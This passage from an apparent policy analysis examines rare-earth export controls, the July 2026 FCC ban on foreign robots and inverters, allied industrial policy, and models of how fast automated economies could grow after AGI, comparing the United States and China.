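A lack of magnets stopped car factories even though magnets cost very little. The IEA estimates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, which implies that rare earths are about 0.05 per cent of that cost. Rare earths make up around 40 per cent of a magnet's cost, so magnets would be about an eighth of one per cent of the car's. If China supplies 94 per cent of the magnets and other sources are poor substitutes (ε = 2), a ban would reduce a carmaker's output by about a third of one per cent, according to the earlier formula for a supplier's power.

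The formula applies to a company that has had time to adapt. In the short run, a carmaker without magnets can't finish its cars, however little the magnets cost. Over a longer period, the low cost helps because the company can afford to pay far more for a replacement.

The same distinction applies to the IEA's most quoted figure, that full use of the October 2025 controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. The figure is the value of products that depend on the materials, counted as if companies could make none of them without Chinese supplies. It is a reasonable guide to a sudden, complete cut-off, but it would greatly overstate the yearly cost of a control that lasted a decade.

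The IEA's accounts of the 2025 stoppages mention carmakers but not chip toolmakers or data-centre builders. In an ordinary shortage, a toolmaker could easily absorb a fivefold rise in the price of magnets, because the machine they go into sells for tens of millions of dollars. But an export licence specifies the end user, so Beijing could supply the carmaker and refuse the toolmaker. That would be risky for Beijing, because Chinese chipmakers still need foreign tools and the people who repair them.

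The licences also give foreign companies a reason to do more of their manufacturing in China. Electronic components that contain the magnets don't need a licence under the April 2025 rule, according to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*. A company that can't get magnets for its own factory may be able to buy the finished component from a Chinese factory.

### How buyers are adapting

After April 2025, many magnet makers tried replacing the restricted elements with holmium, another rare earth. China then put holmium on its October list. Using less rare earth in each product is harder for Beijing to block. After China briefly cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers together reduced the country's total rare-earth demand by 30 per cent.

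Stockpiles would help in the first months, when a cut-off does the most harm. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could stockpile a year's worth of imported magnet materials for a net cost of only about $200 million a year. But most of the material would have to come from China, and Beijing could refuse export licences.

New supply takes longer. The IEA finds that newly announced rare-earth mines outside China take an average of about eight years to open, so one announced after the April 2025 controls might open in 2033. Mines already under way will open sooner, but refineries and magnet factories are lagging behind. By 2035, magnet plants announced by early 2026 could use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are expected to produce.

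Those plants also need Chinese know-how or expensive substitutes for it. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for a process that makes magnets more resistant to heat, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as Chinese equipment. MP Materials, which runs the American mine at Mountain Pass, developed the site with help from the Chinese company Shenghe Resources, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*.

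In June 2026, China cut off ten companies from its dual-use goods, as Seth reported in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (2026). They include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies trying to end American dependence on China. The ban applies to anyone, anywhere, who passes Chinese dual-use goods to any of the ten.

### Retaliation as a cost of wider controls

People who propose controls on robot parts or laboratory instruments usually count the sales that Western companies would lose. They should also count the chance that China responds by withholding magnets. The IEA puts potential American losses from full rare-earth controls at more than $1.5 trillion a year. If a new American control raised the chance of a complete three-month cut-off by five percentage points, the expected cost would be about $19 billion. Even if the IEA's figure is ten times too high, the expected cost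 would be nearly $2 billion, several times the value of the trade that the 2025 rule on laboratory instruments probably affected.

The five percentage points are only an illustration, and a narrow control might not raise the risk at all. But the calculation supports concentrating on a few valuable targets. Controls on chips and lithography machines may be worth the risk, since China has few other ways to get them, while controls on robot gears probably aren't, because China already makes many of its own.

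Retaliation would also hit the United States where it is weak, because American companies have plenty of chips but far fewer robots than China. If a magnet embargo stopped all robot installations for a year, American factories would have about 9 per cent fewer robots than otherwise. In the earlier example of a country with a quarter of the machines it needs (σ = 0.5), a 9 per cent cut in machines would reduce output by 7 per cent, while the same percentage cut in AI labour would reduce it by only 2 per cent. A magnet embargo would therefore do more damage as more of AI's value comes from physical work.

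China can also withhold inputs from US allies, and it tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026. The United States would need Japan's help to control exports of lithography equipment, precision gears or machine tools, so China could break up a coalition to control them by pressuring Japan alone.

### Whether restraint would remove the threat

Supporters of American controls reply that China was building its power to withhold minerals long before Washington restricted chips. The Carnegie Endowment traces that power to a 1986 law that made minerals state property. In 2016 a national plan listed "advantageous" minerals in which China had a surplus, including rare earths, tungsten, germanium, gallium, antimony and graphite. China has since restricted exports of all six.

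That history shows that China could have withheld these materials even without American chip controls, but not that it would have done so as often. Beijing began drafting its modern export control law in 2017, partly to answer American tariffs and controls, and several of its later measures followed American ones within days or weeks. But China imposed its February and April 2025 measures in response to tariffs, so giving up chip controls would not have prevented them.

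The other reply is that export restrictions become less effective with use, because each one gives buyers more reason to pay for other sources. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) provides some evidence of this, reporting that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025. The IEA projects a fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

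That would weaken China's hold only gradually. Suppose rare earths make up 40 per cent of the costs of a magnet maker outside China, and other sources are again poor substitutes. If the firm bought 90 per cent of its rare earths from China, a ban would reduce its output by 60 per cent. The loss would be 53 per cent if China supplied 85 per cent, and 38 per cent if China supplied 70 per cent.

After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan used less of them and the American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine, but prices fell and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of magnet production kept growing. Beijing can push prices down again by granting export licences freely for a few years, which would shrink the premium that new refineries depend on.

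## Building the scarce inputs at home

A government can also respond to a bottleneck by producing more of the scarce input at home. If a country has plenty of chips but too few machines, making more machines can raise its output more than extra chips would. It can also widen the country's lead over a rival more than cutting the rival's chip supply would.

### Denial and construction compared

Take σ = 0.5 again, and suppose the United States has one unit of AI labour but only a quarter of the machines to match it (C = 1, K = 0.25). By the earlier figures, China has about a seventh of the computing power and five times as many robots, so its C is 0.143 and its K is 1.25. The formula Y = 2CK/(C + K) then gives:

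- United States: 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40
- China: 2 × 0.143 × 1.25 / 1.393 = 0.26

| Change | US output | China's output | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| US doubles its chips | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| China loses half its chips | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| US doubles its machines | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 2.6 |
| China loses half its chips and US doubles its machines | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 4.9 |

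Doubling the machines raises American output by two thirds, while doubling the chips raises it by a ninth. Building machines also increases the difference between American and Chinese output more than halving China's chips does, though halving China's chips raises the ratio slightly more. The difference is the better measure if Washington mainly wants American factories to produce more. The ratio may matter more in a long war, when each side has to replace what the other destroys.

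Building the scarce inputs at home is slow. *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that American factories installed 12 per cent more robots in 2025 than the year before. But a year's installations are only about a tenth of the number in use, so doubling the stock at this pace would take about ten years even if no robot wore out. In the example, a little over four years of installations would add as much to the difference as halving China's chips.

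The example also depends on a guess about how far American machines fall short of American AI labour, which nobody has measured, and on a guess about σ. If σ were 2, doubling the chips would raise output by 63 per cent and doubling the machines by only 30 per cent.

### Electricity

Faster permits and grid connections are the cheapest way to ease a bottleneck, because private companies already want to build and only need permission. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told grid operators to stop studying proposed power plants one at a time. Operators now study the plants in groups and favour projects that are ready to build. That year Congress also set deadlines of one or two years for most federal environmental reviews.

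These reforms haven't removed the long waits described earlier, and federal deadlines do little when a county refuses to rezone land. In the pessimistic scenario for 2035 that Goujon and colleagues describe, Congress remains deadlocked over permits while states and towns resist new data centres.

A quicker option is to connect data centres that agree to use less power when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by an average of 0.25 per cent. That is enough for about 80 data centres the size of Colossus 2. The estimate leaves out congestion on particular power lines, so the real figure is probably lower. But accepting these cuts is well worthwhile for a data centre's owner, since a chip that waits a year for power loses a fifth of a five-year working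 life.

New power plants also need turbines and transformers. Manufacturers have begun to expand, but they are wary because makers of gas turbines built too much capacity around 2000 and suffered when orders collapsed. GE Vernova planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts of gas turbines a year by the second half of 2026, and in September 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a transformer factory in Virginia costing about $457 million. Orders from utilities and data centres probably encouraged this expansion more than any subsidy did. A government could encourage more by promising to buy transformers that utilities don't take, which would protect manufacturers if orders collapsed again.

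American tariffs make it harder to build these inputs at home. A large transformer is mainly a steel core with copper windings, and in April 2026 the administration set a 50 per cent duty on many steel, aluminium and copper products, according to Taft's *Trump Amends Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports*. The administration put some power equipment and fixed industrial machinery in a temporary category with lower duties. The lower duties help a utility importing a finished transformer, but a company that builds transformers in the United States may still pay the full duty on imported metal. If imported metal made up 30 per cent of the company's costs, the duty would raise those costs by 15 per cent.

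### Automated laboratories

Public programmes for automated laboratories are much smaller. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $100 million for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories". Huawei's data centre at Horinger cost about 64 times as much, by the estimate given earlier. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science and to review which federal laboratories could run AI-directed experiments.

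Canada started earlier. In 2023 its government gave the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium about C$200 million for AI-run laboratories.

Early results from such laboratories are promising but disputed. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made dozens of target materials in 17 days, but other chemists questioned whether any of them were new. Public money may do more good in these laboratories than in robotics, because one remote laboratory can serve many universities that couldn't each afford their own. This funding would do little to speed up drug trials.

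### Robots and machine tools

The United States had no fully funded national robotics strategy as of April 2026, when Robbins (2026), the head of a trade association for makers of robots and uncrewed vehicles, testified to a House subcommittee. Robbins contrasted this with a Chinese state venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion), though that fund also covers AI and other technologies. Robbins' members would gain from American spending. Robbins also cited an estimate that only 8.3 per cent of American manufacturing firms use robots, so a strategy that helped only robot makers would leave them short of customers.

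Washington has concentrated on imports instead. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating, under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, whether foreign robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. In the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), issued on 28 October 2026, Trump accepted the department's finding that they did but imposed no tariffs. Stan reports that officials must negotiate with trading partners of their choice and update the president within 180 days. He could then impose tariffs or quotas, or start a programme to encourage investment in American production.

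Trump had good reason to hesitate. The Chinese news site iFeng (2026) reports that the investigation covers computer-controlled machines that cut and grind metal, and that critics had warned tariffs would raise manufacturers' equipment costs. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. American output would have to grow by 63 to 83 per cent to replace those imports. If a new factory bought half its machine tools abroad, a 25 per cent tariff could raise its total machine-tool costs by 12.5 per cent.

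The most precise machines would be the hardest to replace. Sun found no confirmed American volume producer of precision grinders or the grinders that finish small gears. A company making robot gearboxes in Ohio would therefore need foreign machines, and a tariff would make its gearboxes more expensive.

Some foreign robot makers are expanding in the United States. The Taiwanese outlet Yam News (2026) names FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, as well as Teradyne Robotics, the American owner of Universal Robots. It also quotes Bob Little, a former robotics strategist at the components maker Novanta, who worries more about sensors, actuators and precision gears, which the new plants may still have to import.

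### The July 2026 ban on foreign robots and inverters

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and radio equipment, has gone further than the tariff investigation. On 28 July 2026 it barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots and power inverters from the American market.

Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before a company can import or sell them. A 2019 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, requires the agency to keep a "Covered List" of equipment it won't authorise, but the agency can't add to the list on its own initiative. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) says it had to accept two findings sent on 27 July by a group of agencies convened by the White House. The findings warned that foreign governments could spy on Americans through the devices or control the devices remotely, and that relying on foreign supply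 was itself a danger. The administration had a ban the next day, when its tariff investigation had been running for almost eleven months.

The robot ban covers machines that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have sensors, a network connection and control software. Humanoids and four-legged robots are the main targets, but the law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the definition also includes many robotic vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. Fixed industrial arms are exempt, according to White & Case's *US Federal Communications Commission prohibits new foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots*, and so are medical robots, drones and road vehicles. The ban therefore does not cover most of the robots that American factories use.

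A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) lists further exemptions. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can still import and sell models that the agency had already authorised. The ban doesn't affect federal government purchases. A manufacturer can apply to the Department of War for "conditional approval" of a new robot, but it has to submit a detailed plan for moving production to the United States.

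The ban applies to American companies too. A robot counts as foreign unless it is built in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* notes that a robot designed and built in the United States can fail this test. Actuators typically make up 40 to 60 per cent of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to a Gavekal Technologies estimate in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished. An American humanoid with imported actuators would therefore fail even if every other part were American.

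The U.S. ban on foreign-made humanoid robots will do little to hold back China. In *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, Chan (2026) quotes Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li as saying the ban "will not materially slow" Chinese humanoid development, because China has a large manufacturing base and other export markets. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. In *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, Ma (2026) reports that Unitree warned investors its future models might not reach American buyers, but that its main existing products remain authorised.

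American researchers have more to lose. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, looked at 31 papers led by American universities that used humanoid or four-legged robots, and 28 of them used Unitree's. Nvidia also based a humanoid reference design, released in June, on a Unitree body. A laboratory with $100,000 can buy five robots at $20,000 each. If the only new models available cost $50,000, it can buy two and will run fewer experiments.

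Most of this harm is still to come, because laboratories can keep buying the older Chinese models. It will grow as those models become outdated, and it could come suddenly if the FCC blocks imports of them. Since October 2025 the FCC has had a procedure for stopping imports of equipment that it authorised before adding it to its list. It used the procedure in June 2026 against equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, and has proposed doing the same to some foreign drones.

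Start-ups that build their own robots also face a shortage of parts. Michael Perry of Persona AI, a humanoid maker in Houston, told Nikkei Asia that builders were already competing for scarce actuators, ball screws and batteries. Peter Cowhey, a trade scholar and former FCC official, called the ban "an incoherent policy of forcing import substitution" because it contains no mechanism for producing American substitutes.

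The best defence of the ban is that American robot makers are an infant industry that could compete if it had time to learn. Suppose a maker's unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. A company that has built 5,000 robots has doubled its output about 3.3 more times than one that has built 500, so its unit cost is less than half the smaller company's. Without protection, American customers would buy the cheaper robot and the American maker would never catch up. Robbins argues that this happened with small drones, where subsidised Chinese companies took most of the market before the US government responded.

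Protection works only if the American maker then sells enough robots to learn from, and the ban does not create customers. Robbins also argues that robots improve mainly through use, since each one in use provides data and exposes faults. By that argument, a laboratory or warehouse that gives up a cheap Chinese robot without replacing it sets American robotics back. The ban worsens the country's own bottleneck in the short run, and it is worthwhile only if American makers learn fast enough to eventually supply more robots than imports would have.

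Officials have already had to soften such bans. On 20 August, 23 days after the first announcement, the FCC limited the inverter ban to grid-connected devices and exempted those that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit. This should reduce the cost to builders of solar and battery projects, though the inverters they need most are grid-connected. By then, the FCC had also amended its December 2025 ban on foreign drones four times.

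### Matching China's scale with allies

The July ban covers robots from Japan and Germany as well as China, which is the opposite of what Goujon and colleagues recommend. They argue that no Western country alone can match China, because Chinese firms have a vast protected home market whose sales help them cut costs and pay for research. The United States and its partners would have to combine their markets to create one of similar size.

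To do this, the allies would lower trade barriers among themselves and open government contracts to one another's companies. They would coordinate subsidies so that several countries didn't each pay for the same kind of factory. They would jointly raise tariffs on the Chinese products they most need to replace, and agree on a further tariff that would take effect automatically if China withheld critical inputs. Partners with cheap electricity would share it in return for access to advanced computing.

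In industrial robots, the allies lack buyers more than producers. China is a larger market than the rest of the world combined. Excluding Chinese exports, foreign makers built about twice as many robots as Chinese makers did in 2025, but they sold 159,000 of them in China. If Beijing shut them out, buyers elsewhere would have to install 65 per cent more robots a year to make up for the lost sales. Tax breaks for factories that buy robots would help close that gap, while an import ban that includes allied machines would make it harder to close.

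Rhodium's scenarios for 2035 suggest how much cooperation might achieve. Each cell in the table gives the G7+ bloc's score first and China's second, on the earlier scale from 0 to 4.

| Layer | 2026 | 2035, allies cooperate | 2035, allies divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
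| Connected devices, including robots | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |

The 2035 scores are assumptions, not forecasts, but people who favour the coalition chose them, and even in their best case China stays ahead in materials and devices. The allies' largest gain over China comes from avoiding the bad scenario, in which unilateral American tariffs hurt partners and drive some towards Chinese suppliers.

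Such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Each government wants the new factories on its own territory, and each has companies that would rather buy cheap Chinese parts. The conditional approvals might be a start if the Department of War grants them mainly to allied manufacturers. There is some precedent, since Nikkei Asia's source says the government let some companies keep importing internet routers from outside China, but seldom Chinese-made ones.

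### The argument over industrial policy

Many economists doubt that governments can do any of this well. In a set of slides titled *Ten Lessons for Industrial Policy and One Chart*, Steven Davis (2026) of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues that subsidies and trade barriers create companies that depend on them and lobby to keep them, so the policies survive even when they fail. He adds that politics distorts well-designed plans, and that executives learn to please officials instead of improving their products. Davis is especially wary of vague aims such as "beat China", because nobody can tell when a policy has achieved them.

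The July ban has most of these faults. It has no measurable target and no end date, and its beneficiaries have already asked for more. Evan Beard, whose company Standard Bots makes industrial robot arms, praised the ban and urged the FCC to extend it to fixed arms, the machines American factories use most. Kevin O'Hanlon of the Global Electronics Association worries instead that the next administration could easily reverse such measures, which makes companies hesitate to invest because of them. If the sceptics are right about lobbying, the ban will last longer than O'Hanlon fears, but investors can't count on that.

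Supporters of industrial policy reply that Chinese subsidies already shape robot prices, so the market wouldn't be free even if other governments stayed out of it. A warehouse operator buying the cheapest robot also has no reason to consider what its country would lose if China later cut off supplies. Both points justify some public support, but they don't show which companies or products deserve it.

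Davis doesn't oppose every intervention. He gives three examples that largely achieved their aims: the Manhattan Project, the moon landing and Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Their goals were clear, and he adds that it helps if a policy expires naturally. He also thinks better policy could help with supply chokepoints and energy reliability, among other areas, and calls restrictive permitting a "negative" industrial policy that the government should fix or end.

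By those standards, the power programmes are easier to defend than the robot ban. Permitting reform doesn't require officials to choose winning companies, and anyone can count the gigawatts that grid operators connect each year. A purchase guarantee for transformers could end once utilities were receiving them within a year of ordering. For robots, the closest equivalent would be a temporary tax credit for any factory that installs one from an American or allied maker. Congress could judge the credit by the number of robots installed.

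## Whether bottlenecks delay or erase a chip lead

Suppose the United States gets very capable AI two years before China but then has to wait for the robots and factories needed to put it to physical use. If China's AI arrives during that wait, the two countries may start at the same time, or China may start first if it already has the factories.

### A lead that depends on the later of two dates

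In this example, a country's rapid growth begins once it has both AI good enough to run most production and enough complementary inputs, all represented here by robots. Growth therefore starts when the later of the two arrives. The dates in the table are invented, and the United States has a two-year lead in AI in every case.

| | US AI, robots | Rival's AI, robots | US starts | Rival starts | Result |
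| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead survives | 2028, 2027 | 2030, 2029 | 2028 | 2030 | US two years ahead |
| Lead vanishes | 2028, 2032 | 2030, 2032 | 2032 | 2032 | Level |
| Lead reverses | 2028, 2032 | 2030, 2030 | 2032 | 2030 | Rival two years ahead |

Waiting for robots erases the American lead only if the rival's AI arrives before the wait ends. For example, if the rival's AI arrived in 2035, the United States could wait until 2032 and still start three years ahead.

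The value of a chip control differs just as much across the rows. Delaying the rival's AI by one more year lengthens the American lead by a year in the top row and shortens the rival's lead by a year in the bottom row. In the middle row, the rival is waiting for robots anyway, so a control would have to delay its AI by more than two years to have any effect. If American robots arrived in 2030 instead of 2032, the United States would be two years ahead in the middle row and level with the rival in the bottom row.

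Which row fits best depends on what is delaying robots. If it is a lack of software that can control a hand, the country with the best AI will probably also get useful robots first and keep its lead. If it is a lack of motors, gearboxes and assembly plants, China is likely to be ready sooner.

### The industrial explosion

A country would move from slow to rapid growth gradually, not on a single date. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. First, AI watches human workers through phones or other sensors and tells each one what to do next. Later, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. Eventually, very small machines assemble products from the molecular scale up, and the stock of machines might double in days or weeks.

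Davidson and Hadshar guess that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They get roughly a doubling from bringing workers closer to the level of the best workers, a tripling from running firms as well as the best firms, and another doubling from moving office workers to manual jobs.

The tripling looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reports that a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than an average one from the same inputs. Only about a third of the differences between plants come from things AI could fix, such as poor management. On those figures, better-run firms would add about 17 per cent, and the total gain would be less than fivefold.

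Even a smaller gain would matter, because this stage, in which AI supervises human workers, needs no robots. China has about 120 million factory workers, judging by its number of robots and its robots per worker. But each AI supervisor uses part of a chip's capacity. If one H100-equivalent could run the supervisors for ten workers, China's 2.7 million H100-equivalents could cover 27 million workers, less than a quarter of the total. The United States has far more chips and roughly a tenth as many factory workers. Chip controls could therefore hold back Chinese industry at this stage even though China has plenty of robots.

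Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than rapid progress in AI research and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but making millions of robots takes years. They tentatively estimate that with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology, the number of robots would double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

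### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the one-year figure with official statistics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. The calculation uses American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

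If an economy made only machines, and 100 machines built 100 more in a year after replacing those that wore out, the stock would double every year. If people took half the new machines for their own use, the stock would grow by 50 per cent a year and double in about 20 months. With 402 industries, a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann can find the mix in which they all grow together as fast as possible, each supplying what the others need. Binder finds that the American economy could double its physical output in about a year if it reinvested everything, and in 20 months if it reinvested half.

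The answer assumes that AI does all the cognitive work and controls robots well enough to replace every manual worker in the industries that matter. It also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, with no new inventions, and that the economy shifts from consumer goods and services towards machinery, metals and construction.

Binder argues that most departures from these assumptions would change the answer only slightly. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so poorer ores would hardly slow growth. Switching from fossil fuels to solar and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. That last claim assumes that workers can retrain quickly, for example from shop assistant to precision grinder.

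Costs may matter more than Binder's essay suggests. It says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate. In the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years, if factories keep their current operating hours.

The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. The disagreement with more cautious economists is mainly about whether full automation will happen. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair because input-output tables can show how fast automated factories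 could multiply, but not whether AI will learn to run them or whether governments and voters will allow it.

### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every d years once growth begins, a head start of L years multiplies the leader's output by

2^(L/d)

by the time the rival starts. Binder's example is a two-year head start with yearly doubling, which gives the leader four times the production it would otherwise have. But a rival may start from a larger base. If the rival's industry is b times as large as the leader's, it cancels the head start when b equals 2^(L/d), so the leader breaks even with a lead of

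L = d × log₂ b

With b = 3, the United States would need a lead of about 1.6 years if output doubles every year, and 3.2 years if it doubles every two years.

SCSP's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) gives China nearly 35 per cent of the world's gross manufacturing output and the United States about 12 per cent, which makes b about 3. The gap is smaller in value added, which counts the steel in a car only once, whereas gross output counts it at both the steel mill and the car factory. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) cites World Bank value-added figures of about 28 per cent for China and 17 per cent for the United States, which makes b about 1.6. China has about five times as many robots in use as the United States.

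If allies are counted with the United States, China would be the side that needs a head start. According to a table from Cargoson, a logistics software company, the European Union accounted for 16.2 per cent of world manufacturing value added in 2024, Japan for 5.2 per cent and South Korea for 2.5 per cent. Together with the United States, they account for 41 per cent, which lowers b to 0.67.

| Measure of industry | b | Break-even US lead, doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
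| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value added, US alone | 1.6 | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Gross output, US alone | 3 | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Robots in use, US alone | 5 | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Value added, US with EU, Japan and South Korea | 0.67 | None: China needs 0.3 | None: China needs 0.6 | None: China needs 1.1 |

The true b for the United States alone is probably above 1.6, because rapid growth would depend most on machinery and metals, where China is stronger than in manufacturing as a whole. The allied figure is too favourable if the United States doesn't share its best AI. With yearly doubling, an ally that gets the AI a year late contributes half as much. If all three allies got it a year late, b would be about 0.95, and the allies would have almost no margin over China.

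The allied share is also shrinking. *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, finds that the OECD countries' share of output in advanced industries fell from 64 per cent in 2012 to 58 per cent in 2022.

America's present lead in AI models would not be enough on its own if output doubled every year. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from about two to 14 months, while break-even for b = 3 is 19 months. If output doubled every six months, break-even would be about ten months, which is within that range. *Part 3* estimates that output could double every four to eight months without new technology, because automated factories could do without offices, use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that needed more workers but less equipment.

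### Why early leads are smaller than the formula says

Growth would start more slowly than the formula assumes, because the American economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines, and shifting towards them takes time. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models this shift and uses energy output as the best single guide to the economy's size. In its model, if factories keep today's hours and new plants start work immediately, energy output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 and reaches eight times its original level after 7.7.

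Suppose two identical countries follow this path two years apart. When the leader's energy output has quadrupled, the follower's has about doubled, so the leader produces about twice as much. This ratio rises to about 2.9 once both are growing at their steady rate. A two-year lead would then be just about enough to match a rival three times as large.

A country racing to make weapons might gain an advantage sooner, because in the same model, machinery and metal production double within months. Power supply takes longer to double because the economy already uses so much power and power plants need a lot of equipment.

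China would probably get through the shift faster, since it already makes more of the necessary machinery. Its steady growth might also be faster. Binder could not find reliable Chinese input-output data but expects a somewhat shorter doubling time there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment for the same output.

A small difference in growth rates can outweigh a head start. Suppose the United States starts two years early and doubles its output every 1.2 years, while China doubles its output every year. If both began at the same size, China would catch up 12 years after the American start. By then, American output would have grown about a thousandfold, and the model would no longer be very useful. If China began at three times the American starting size, it would catch up two and a half years after the American start.

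### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 Forethought podcast episode, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance, and whether they might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

One such advantage could be saving, because a government that can hold down consumption can put more of the country's output into new factories. *Part 2* gives a way to measure the effect. With factories running around the clock and a half-year delay before new plants work, a country that invests half its output doubles its energy production in 4.3 years and quadruples it in 6.6. A country that invests 30 per cent takes 5.3 and 8.5 years. The country that invests more gains a year by the first doubling and nearly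 two by the second, enough to cancel most of a two-year lead in AI. China already invests about 40 per cent of its output, roughly twice the American share.

The advantage is limited. In the model, raising the saving rate above about 70 per cent has no effect, because the industries that make machines can't absorb more investment. A democracy might also save far more than usual, as Americans did during the Second World War, if its citizens thought they were in an arms race.

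China would still need enough AI labour to run these factories. Commenters on *Part 1* doubted that production of the most advanced chips could double every year. Binder thinks chips are unlikely to be the bottleneck, but conceded that the tables might hide the problem by grouping chips with other products. If chip output grows more slowly than robot output, chips will become the scarce input again during the industrial explosion. China would then have factories that could copy themselves but too little computing power to run the copies, and the controls on chipmaking tools would matter more than ever.

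### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The formula 2^(L/d) gives the leader a fixed advantage because d stays the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what would happen if growth itself kept accelerating. Larger economies would then grow faster, because they could put more output into building workers and improving technology. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

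Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another, with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.1. After four years the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller only to 1.67, so the ratio has gone from two to six. Half a year later it is 11.

If countries didn't trade, the largest economy would end up with almost all of the world's output. With trade, a country can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output. Otherwise the others can trade among themselves as a bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half if it leads in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

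That threshold is harder to meet if growth depends on factories. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea have 41 per cent of world manufacturing, and much of American GDP is services that would do little to help build robots.

No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would also be expensive. An American company without access to ASML's lithography machines would have to rediscover how to make them. Davidson thinks a country might still break off trade if growth were fast enough to recover the loss within months, or might reduce its trade gradually.

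Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. AI labour becomes more valuable when people combine it with factories, manual workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore want to sell their services abroad. Workers in a German factory, for example, might use an American model to learn how to build better robots with their existing machines. The new robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factory's owners might keep most of the profit.

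Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. In the most likely version, the United States and its allies would extend the present chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

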